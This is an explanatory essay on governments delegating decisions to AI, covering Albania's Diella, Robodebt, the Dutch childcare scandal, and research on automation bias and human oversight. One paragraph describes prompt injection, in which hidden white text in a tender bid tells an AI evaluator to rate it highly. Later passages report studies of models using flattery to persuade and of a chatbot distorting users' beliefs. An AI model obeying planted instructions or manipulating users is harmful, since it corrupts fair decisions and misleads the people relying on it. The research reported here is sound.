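Under the published plan, Diella would work on four parts of a tender: drafting the terms of reference, specifying who is eligible to bid, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid (McCarthy Tétrault, *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, 2025). A human procurement expert would review each recommendation before it became official.

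The tasks on that list can determine who wins a contract, even though choosing the winner is not one of them. If the eligibility rules for a road contract require bidders to have built three bridges in the past five years, and only one local firm has done so, the winner is settled before the evaluation begins. The reviewing expert would need to know the market well enough to notice this.

The legal basis for using AI in procurement predates the minister. Amendments passed in 2024 allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions and other digital purchasing, monitor contracts, and automate the freezing and unfreezing of tenders after a complaint. The last use may deserve the most attention, because freezing a tender is a decision with immediate effects. Brojka points out that the amendments don't say how the state will monitor such systems or which institution will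 be liable when something goes wrong.

Progress since the announcement has been slow. In March 2026, Rama said he wanted the AI-based procurement reform finished in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). By May, local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had raised no objection to them, as Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports. Rama said building the system could begin. In September, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development".

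In November, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, so firms would no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). He also said a second system, Gjoni, would "soon" join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes.

| Task | Stage of the decision | Human review | Position by November 2026 |
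|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people use e-Albania and obtain documents | Gathering information, carrying out | Not specified | In use since January 2025 |
| Keeping a file on each business | Gathering information | Not specified | Announced |
| Checking bidders' documents | Analysis | Procurement expert | Planned |
| Drafting terms, eligibility rules and price limits | Generating options | Procurement expert | Planned |
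| Freezing and unfreezing tenders | Carrying out | Not specified | Allowed by law |

More than a year after Diella's appointment, there was no public evidence that it had drafted, scored or awarded a tender. As a chatbot, however, it had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives a later total of more than three million.

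Diella may never do the procurement work. Brojka understands that AKSHI will buy a different AI system for that, and describes the ministerial announcement as political communication bordering on public relations. Rama has also said that he is not delegating final decisions to Diella. If the new system gains influence over contracts, it will probably do so without a cabinet post, through the specifications and the daily habits of procurement staff.

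### AI in lawmaking

Diella's other announced role is in parliament. In October 2025, Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant one AI assistant for each Socialist member. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed, draw on knowledge of EU law and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026.

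A member who uses such an assistant still casts the vote, so nobody else reviews its advice. A summary of a missed debate is fairly harmless if the transcript is easy to find. Suggested responses are riskier when every member of the governing party receives them from the same supplier. Parliament is supposed to supervise the government, but if a government agency runs the assistants, ministers could influence what members say. Under the plan, opposition members would not have assistants.

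Albania has also used AI to translate EU law and bring its own legislation into line with it, a requirement for every candidate country. The software helps with analysis and drafting, but parliament still has to pass the resulting laws. Brojka says the government introduced this use of AI with little public transparency or scrutiny.

Fitting national law to EU law is a sensible use of a language model, because the source text is public and a lawyer can compare the two versions line by line. But there is an enormous amount of text to compare, and an error can be as small as one word. If a draft says that an inspector "may" close an unsafe factory where the EU text says "must", the sentence still reads normally in Albanian. A member of parliament who asks an assistant to summarise the bill will not notice the change unless the assistant has compared the bill with the EU text.

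### Robodebt

Governments handed decisions to software long before language models existed, and two of those cases led to public inquiries. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Its software did little more than compare two sets of records and do simple division.

Australian benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. Claimants reported this themselves, while the tax office held the yearly totals that employers had declared. Robodebt spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the job and compared the result with the claimant's reports. If the two differed, the person received a letter asking for an explanation or for payslips that could be years old. If the person did not reply or could not prove the real figures, the system treated the averaged income as official and calculated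 a debt from it.

Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no shifts and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Although every report she made was true, the software would flag 13 fortnights in which she had apparently earned A$1,000 and declared nothing.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department left most of that work to the people it was accusing. It saved labour by treating a mismatch as enough to establish a debt, rather than as a reason to investigate, as it had before.

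Several people could have stopped this. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income this way did not fit the law. The proposal to cabinet left out their advice, and the government counted the expected savings in its budget. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal set aside some of the debts because an average did not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The department did not appeal those rulings or change its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them.

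In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement for the victims found that the state had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

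Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for any official to check. The scheme failed mainly because people kept it running despite legal advice and tribunal rulings against it. A more capable AI system might have flagged that casual workers rarely earn the same amount every fortnight, but it would not have fixed the failure to act on that advice and those rulings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

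In the Dutch childcare benefit system, software was used to select whom to investigate, and officials imposed the penalties. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to show later that they had been entitled to it. From 2013, the tax administration used a risk model trained on past applications to score new ones for the likelihood of error. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

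Applications with the highest scores went to an official for review. According to Amnesty International, the official received no information about why the model had given a high score. The official therefore knew that a family was under suspicion but had nothing specific to check. The official would ask for more documents, and the administration could stop the payments in the meantime.

Errors had severe consequences because the administration read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and could prove only part of her required contribution to childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000, not just the amount in doubt. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or jobs as they tried to repay.

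Officials said that the law gave them no discretion, and the country's highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019. In 2017, one of the tax administration's own lawyers had warned that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. Parents who asked to see their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

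*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and later counts were higher. The data protection authority separately found that the tax administration had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

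The risk model was only part of the cause. Human fraud teams picked out many of the families without it, and the harsh repayment rule would have ruined families even if officials had chosen them at random. But the model made some families more likely than others to face that rule, and it made the selection look neutral. Brojka credits the Netherlands and other EU countries with later finding out how their welfare algorithms had produced discriminatory results, explaining this to citizens and withdrawing the systems. These steps came years too late for the parents, but they are a fair reason to prefer software that outsiders can examine.

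### The case for delegating

Despite both scandals, Albania could still be right to want software in its procurement offices. Robodebt replaced more careful manual checks, whereas the alternative to software in Albania is officials with a long record of corruption cases. Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where almost everybody knows someone on the other side of a deal.

Where corruption is common, even an honest official is in a difficult position. If her cousin's firm submits the best bid, she must either pick it and look corrupt or reject it and waste public money. Software has no relatives to favour or protect, and nobody can influence it with job offers or hospitality. It can apply the same rule to every bid, at any hour, and record each step. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* similarly argues that standard processes limit patronage and favouritism.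 It quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption scholar at King's College London, who thinks Diella is "worth exploring" if it could help.

Faster decisions in themselves reduce the opportunity for bribery. When a permit takes six months, an official has time to suggest that a payment would help. If software issues it in a minute, the official has much less to offer in return for a bribe.

These are good arguments for taking discretion away from officials who abuse it. Many of them also support using a published formula in a spreadsheet, which is as resistant to bribery as a language model and much easier to check. They all rest on the assumption that corruption happens when somebody assesses the bids, but it can also happen before or after.

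Suppose software scores the bids for a tender on price and experience. Firm A gets 90 points for price and 60 for experience, and firm B gets 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If the two count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. An official who wants B to win only has to change the weights before the tender opens. The software will then score the bids correctly and B will win, and the record will show that everyone followed the rules.

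Corruption can also enter an AI system through its training data. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders will learn to favour the firms that won them, including those that won through bribes, and will help to make the results look legitimate. She recommends removing tenders that raised suspicions of corruption. That would help, but fraud that nobody noticed, including the most skilful, would stay in the training data as an example of good procurement.

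Text in a bid can also influence the language model that assesses it. A firm could add an instruction to rate the offer highly, perhaps in white text that no person would see on the page. Developers can reduce this risk, which does not arise when an official reads the bids on paper.

The people who run the software may have the most influence, and in Albania the agency that runs Diella, AKSHI, is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse managers there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest and have frozen more than €40 million in assets. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to commit the alleged offences. But someone who can change the system's instructions or its access to data could affect hundreds of contracts at once, whereas a corrupt procurement officer can usually affect only the contracts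 she handles.

The case includes allegations that a technology businessman was kidnapped and intimidated to make him withdraw from a tender, according to *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (El País, 2026). Software that evaluates bids would do nothing to prevent this, because if a gang frightens off every rival, even an incorruptible evaluator will correctly find that the remaining bid is the best one.

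Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told the same newspaper that AI could become "a black box that centralises power" if the institutions around it lack integrity. Rama's other reforms carry some of the same risk. He says ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders, because a central purchasing body now runs them. This change did not require AI and may well have done more than Diella to keep ministers away from contracts. But it also means that a corrupt group would need to capture fewer offices to control tenders.

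A safer use of software is to look for signs of corruption and leave a person to decide what to do about them. Brazil's federal comptroller uses a system called Alice to look for signs of fraud in public purchasing, and auditors in Portugal use AI to cover more contracts than their staff could alone. If such a system misses a suspicious tender, the auditors are no worse off than before, and if it flags an innocent firm, an investigator can clear the firm by checking the papers. The Dutch case shows that this works only if the investigator knows why the system raised the alarm and somebody checks each flag before it costs anyone money.

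### Reasons that a citizen can contest

Officials usually have to give reasons for a decision that goes against someone, partly so that the person can point out errors that only they can see. The casual worker in the Robodebt example knew which months she had worked. If the department had told her "we assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year", she could have answered in one sentence. Instead, its letter showed only a discrepancy and asked for old payslips, so she had to work out what the department had assumed.

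Reasons also let a court or tribunal test whether the decision was lawful. A judge can't tell from "The model gave you a high score" whether nationality affected the result. An official who has to write down why a family must repay €10,000 is also more likely to notice that the evidence is weak, which is one reason the same person should make the decision and write the letter.

Officials don't always explain their decisions well. They send standard letters too, and a busy official may decide first and find the reasons afterwards. Simple software can do better because it can record exactly which requirement a bidder failed and when the missing certificate expired. A system that learns its own patterns has no such rule behind its decision, and a fluent letter written by a language model would not provide one.

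When officials cannot give the real grounds for a decision, the person affected can still appeal but has to guess what to argue against. Those who win will mostly be people with lawyers, time and well-kept records. The administration also loses information, since complaints are one of the main ways it learns that a rule is wrong. The law on automated decisions gives some people a right to an explanation, but that right does little to help them if nobody in the office knows why the decision was made.

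Rama seems to have accepted part of this. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that losing bidders will want "to check every single page of the process", and will be able to follow it and check it manually. He acknowledges that this differs from the original idea, in which the process would have stayed on Diella's screen. This is an improvement because a losing firm could find out that the software had misread its certificate. But the pages may not show why the tender required three bridges. To learn that, the firm needs an official who chose the requirement, or at least understood it well enough to defend it.

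## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations

Officials, commanders and directors are supposed to check decisions prepared by software before approving them. Researchers have tested how well people do this in tasks such as identifying aircraft and judging tissue samples. People accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. How often they make either mistake depends on who they are, what they know about the case and how the advice reaches them.

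### How approval becomes routine

Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker software that recommends granting or refusing each claim. In her first week she reads every file in full and finds that the software is nearly always right. By the third month she has a backlog, and she reads closely only when something looks odd. This is a reasonable way to save time, but she will miss any error in a file that looks normal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more oversights of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

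*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of language models, reports that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about at once.

The Minab case suggests that extra time helps reviewers little unless they have independent information. A caseworker who sees only the data the software used can confirm that the software followed its rules, but not that the claimant's recorded income is correct.

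What she sees first also matters. If the words "refuse: undeclared income" appear before she opens the file, she will probably look for undeclared income and may not notice that the employer has entered the same wages twice. Military planners have a similar problem. Officers given a finished plan have to find its doubtful assumptions, such as how much fuel the tankers can deliver. They would remember these if they had drafted the plan and chosen the assumptions themselves. War on the Rocks warns that weak assumptions may get harder to find as models improve, because more coherent writing can hide them.

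Language models give fluent reasons and write in the same confident voice on every subject, so a reader can't easily tell where a model is weak. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how models and people try to persuade others. The models used calculations and flattery far more often than people did but made false statements about as often, so an argument with more calculations was not necessarily more truthful.

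Finally, the caseworker has to consider what happens to her if she disagrees. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes acceptance the easier choice. Suppose a wrong override would get her into three times as much trouble as accepting a wrong recommendation. To protect herself, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the software is wrong, so if she is 70% sure, she will sign a decision she believes is probably mistaken.

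### Errors that get past a reviewer

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong and d is the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer catches. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% are wrong and the caseworker catches 30% of those, 70 errors pass.

Checking 1,000 files takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, which is less than a day's work, and 167 hours at 10 minutes each, which is about a month's. If the files contain 100 errors and the longer check raises the detection rate from 30% to 80%, the office spends 161 extra hours to catch 50 more errors, or a little over three hours for each. That time is well spent if an error would make a family lose its home, but hard to justify if it would delay a parking permit by a day.

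An Israeli officer said he also spent twenty seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide, which Kahn and colleagues consider "likely incorrect". Drawing on later reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender's output to the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the important decision in Gaza was how large an e to allow, and commanders made it before anyone reviewed individual targets.

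The three quantities also affect one another. Faster software tends to raise N. If the number of recommendations doubles and the office hires nobody, 140 errors will pass even if the caseworker checks as well as before in half the time. Better software lowers e, but it may also lower d, because people check reliable software less. If the error rate falls to 5% and the detection rate to 10%, 45 errors pass. Claimants are better off than when 70 passed, but the caseworker now catches only five errors where she used to catch 30, so a manager could reasonably ask why the office still pays for her review.

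### Tests with aircraft and tissue samples

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

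In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice could be right. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

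In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

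Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, averaging 77% in practice against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later. Statistical adjustment may not remove all of these differences. The study is also limited evidence about how officers would act after two days without sleep, because it used a short exercise done for a little course credit.

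The cadets did respond to how the adviser, human or AI, was described. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in real life if the description were accurate, but in the experiment the description carried no information, because the advice was right or wrong at random. A supplier who exaggerated its testing could presumably have influenced the cadets in the same way.

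AI advice can mislead professionals in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 wrong switches were about 7% of all assessments, but more than half of all switches. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate, although the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

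Other research suggests that experts doing familiar work are less prone to automation bias than most experiments imply. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This is encouraging for hospitals and headquarters as long as staff have time to use their expertise, but a caseworker with 20 seconds per file may be more like the online workers.

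### Deference to language models

Most of this research used systems that give a short answer, such as "enemy aircraft". Language models can answer almost anything, including questions that nobody knows the answer to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested participants who had a reason to be accurate and access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They were less willing to say that they didn't know when the advice was available.

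The paper argues that sensible delegation can't explain this result because the advice was bad, but that depends on whether participants could tell it was bad. If they expected the AI to be as reliable as the ones they use at home, relying on it may have seemed sensible. The consequence for an institution is similar either way. An analyst who would have written "insufficient evidence" may now send the commander an answer, and the commander won't learn that the analyst had doubts.

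Models can also influence what people want to say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people used a chatbot to help them write. The opinions in their text shifted towards those the model suggested, and so did the opinions they held themselves. A minister who edits a speech drafted by a model may therefore become a less independent reviewer while editing it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation for three risks, which the study calls forms of disempowerment potential: that the user would come away with false beliefs, would adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or would hand over decisions that depended on their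 values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Some users asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's text word for word and came back to ask for the next message. Others asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted Claude's answer.

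The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that appeared to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, a typical remark being "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because the study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. The ratings are also approximate. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

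These users handed over decisions even though they had no quota to meet and no supervisor who would question an override. Some wanted to be told what to do. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a company that judges its AI adviser by staff satisfaction could end up rewarding it for taking over their decisions.

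Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. People follow their doctor's advice without losing control of their lives, and any harm depends on whether the advice serves what they want. So the 8% is not the share of people whom Claude harmed. It also shouldn't be applied to an office where the work is mostly routine.

### Good advice that people reject

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine advice they should have followed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The Vincennes case might well lead a navy to train its crews to trust the system more, whereas Minab suggests they should trust it less.

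Kahn and colleagues report that, in the aircraft experiment, cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These rates of apparent algorithm aversion are far higher than those of automation bias, but they probably include many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, because the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore don't show that people reject nearly half of all good advice, though the similar results for cadets and the public are weak evidence that training didn't change aversion.

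Experiments are more informative when they test people and AI separately as well as together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice helped people a great deal, but they would have done better still by accepting all of it.

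### When an override helps

Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its reviewers correct 30 of the 100 errors but change 60 right answers to wrong ones. The final decisions are then right in 870 cases, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The organisation can still truthfully report that its staff caught 30 errors, and the review will appear useful in an audit that covers only the system's mistakes.

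These reviewers wrongly rejected 60 of 900 right answers, or 6.7%. Since they caught 30 errors, they could wrongly reject only 30 right answers, or 3.3%, and still break even. If the system were right 99% of the time and they still caught 30% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.3%, or three wrong rejections in 990. Reviewers therefore have to be much more careful when the system is more accurate. Green similarly says that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions.

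When there are more than two options, a reviewer who overrides the AI can also replace one wrong answer with another. This does not improve accuracy, although the office's records may count it as a correction.

Counting cases also treats all errors as equal. If the system recommends targets, correcting an error may prevent the bombing of a school, while overriding a correct recommendation may let a missile launcher survive until the next day. In the example, reviewers save 30 sites that should not be hit and spare 60 that could lawfully be hit. Their overrides are worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than twice as bad as a missed target, even though accuracy falls by three points. Most people would say it is, though a general whose troops are under fire from the launcher might disagree.

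An office often can't tell which of its overrides were right. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. That difference is visible in the records, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a judge who is too cautious gets little corrective feedback.

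### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In the table, a positive number means that the combination did better than what it is compared with. The unit is roughly one standard deviation, so different tasks can be compared.

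| Experiments | Compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | The better of the two alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among set options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | The better of the two alone | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

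On average, people did better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both. In a test on identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This hypothesis would explain the results for both the birds and the hotel reviews.

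Confidence scores and explanations of the AI's answer again made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so a few explanations may have helped.

Comparing a human-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone is also a demanding test. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may not know whether the tool is better than its doctors, or may find that it is better for some patients and worse for others. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the tool than without it, and there is good evidence that they do.

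In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better. Most of the experiments also predate the spread of capable language models.

Later medical trials with language models fit the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a second trial the following year, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but made the doctors slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second, and both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of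 the three trials.

These results give some support for leaving certain diagnoses to software, but only limited support, because a trial has to use cases that somebody has already written up. On a ward, a doctor also decides which questions to ask and notices when the patient is too frightened to answer them. The software's score is weak evidence of how well it would do if nobody had done that work.

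### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials follow them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

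His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these rules expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a recommendation can increase people's trust in it whether it is good or bad. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

The other objection is that if oversight doesn't catch errors, requiring it may persuade lawmakers and the public to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, because a judge would still decide the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason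 to use it, and if it does, the judge's presence doesn't make the score accurate.

Oversight also gives institutions somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". By his own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had given them such an unreliable system.

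Green's strongest statements go further than his evidence supports. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The bird experiment shows that skilled people can add a good deal to a weaker system, and the cadets' results suggest that some groups resist bad advice better than others. An agency can therefore test whether oversight works for its own staff and software, which is close to what Green recommends.

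A person in the process can also be useful without improving average accuracy. An official who is no better than the software at ordinary cases can still investigate when a claimant says her employer reported the same wages twice. This supports giving claimants a right to reach someone with the power to investigate, but it does little to justify requiring an official to glance at all 1,000 recommendations.

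Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run without people. One difficulty is that the existing human decisions continue in the meantime, and they may be worse. Another is that some evidence has to stay secret. A welfare agency could publish the error rate of its software, but an army that did so for its targeting system would help the enemy to deceive it. Armed forces would need some other body, with access to classified results, to give approval in the public's place.

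### Choices with no agreed right answer

All of these experiments need tasks with known correct answers so that researchers can count errors. An aircraft is friendly or hostile, for example, and a hotel review is real or fake. Many of the decisions that matter most to commanders, directors and ministers have no known correct answer to check against.

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released before trial and still decide differently. One considers such a crime three times as bad as detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong, so she detains only people whose risk is above 25% and releases the defendant. The other considers it nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10%, so he detains the defendant. Neither has made a factual mistake. A more accurate prediction might change the 20%, but the thresholds would still depend on how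 bad each judge considers the two kinds of error.

If the screen shows a judge "high risk" instead of 20%, somebody has already decided how much risk counts as high, perhaps a supplier who never discussed it with a judge. Even a plain number can affect how people weigh their aims. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, in simulated decisions. He therefore considers algorithms better suited to pure predictions than to decisions that balance a prediction against other things.

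Agreement with experts doesn't settle such choices either. Even if nine out of ten generals would agree with a system's recommendation to accept a certain level of casualties, a government may have good reasons to accept fewer.

War on the Rocks leaves decisions about how much risk to accept to the commander, even when software does most of a headquarters' analysis. That is hard to maintain when the software also ranks the plans. Suppose one plan would take a port in two days and lose about 200 soldiers' lives, while another would take five days and lose 50, but give the enemy time to bring up reinforcements. The software may estimate all of this well, but if it lists the faster plan first, its ranking already includes a judgement about how to weigh time against lives. A commander who checks only the estimates will accept that judgement too.

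## The arguments that human decision-makers will become irrelevant

A commander who uses software to rank plans can still reject its ranking. Some researchers argue that this freedom will shrink until people have little say in important decisions, even if they keep their titles and still sign off on those decisions. They expect AI systems to become better, faster or cheaper than people at making decisions, and organisations that delegate to them to beat those that refuse. Institutions would then need human judgement less, and people would eventually lose the skill and standing to take the decisions back.

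Any of these steps could be false even if the one before it is true. For example, calculators have been better at arithmetic than accountants for decades, but accountants still decide which figures belong in the accounts.

### Better, faster or cheaper decisions

An organisation has a reason to delegate if software has even one of these advantages. Suppose a benefits office spends €20 on deciding a claim by hand and gets 4% of claims wrong, while software decides a claim for 10 cents but gets 6% wrong. If each error costs the office €200 to put right, a human decision costs €28 on average and a software decision €12.10. The office saves money by delegating, although it makes 50% more errors. People would be cheaper only if an error cost the office about €1,000 or more. If claimants bear the cost of errors, as they mostly did under Robodebt, the office may compare only the €20 with the 10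 cents.

The evidence so far is strongest for the arguments about speed and cost. The US Air Force's software drafted plans far faster than human planners. In some experiments, AI working alone also did better than people who had its advice, but those experiments used tasks with known answers, and many decisions in war and government have none.

### When rivals delegate

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge of their military decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each state, with A's value first.

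| | B keeps human decisions | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human decisions | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If government B keeps human decision-makers, government A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by delegating to AI. If B delegates, A gets 1 by holding out and 2 by delegating. So A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The fear of being the only one to hold out is enough to make both governments delegate, even if neither trusts AI or wants to give up control.

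If a side that delegates has to pay 1.5 for the harm its software does, for instance in compensation, delegating brings 2.5 against a rival that keeps human decisions and 0.5 against one that delegates. Keeping human decisions still brings 3 and 1, so it becomes the better choice in both cases. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, but both sides have to be liable. If only A is liable, A keeps human decisions, B delegates, and A ends up with 1, which is less than it would get if neither side were liable. A court can hold two companies in the same country to the same rule, but it can rarely do so for two hostile states.

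Rivals who meet repeatedly have another way to avoid delegating, because each can threaten to delegate permanently if the other does. A rival that keeps human decisions then gets 3 in every round, while one that delegates first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. If each round counts for half as much as the one before, both totals are 6. If later rounds count for more than that, keeping human decisions gives the higher total.

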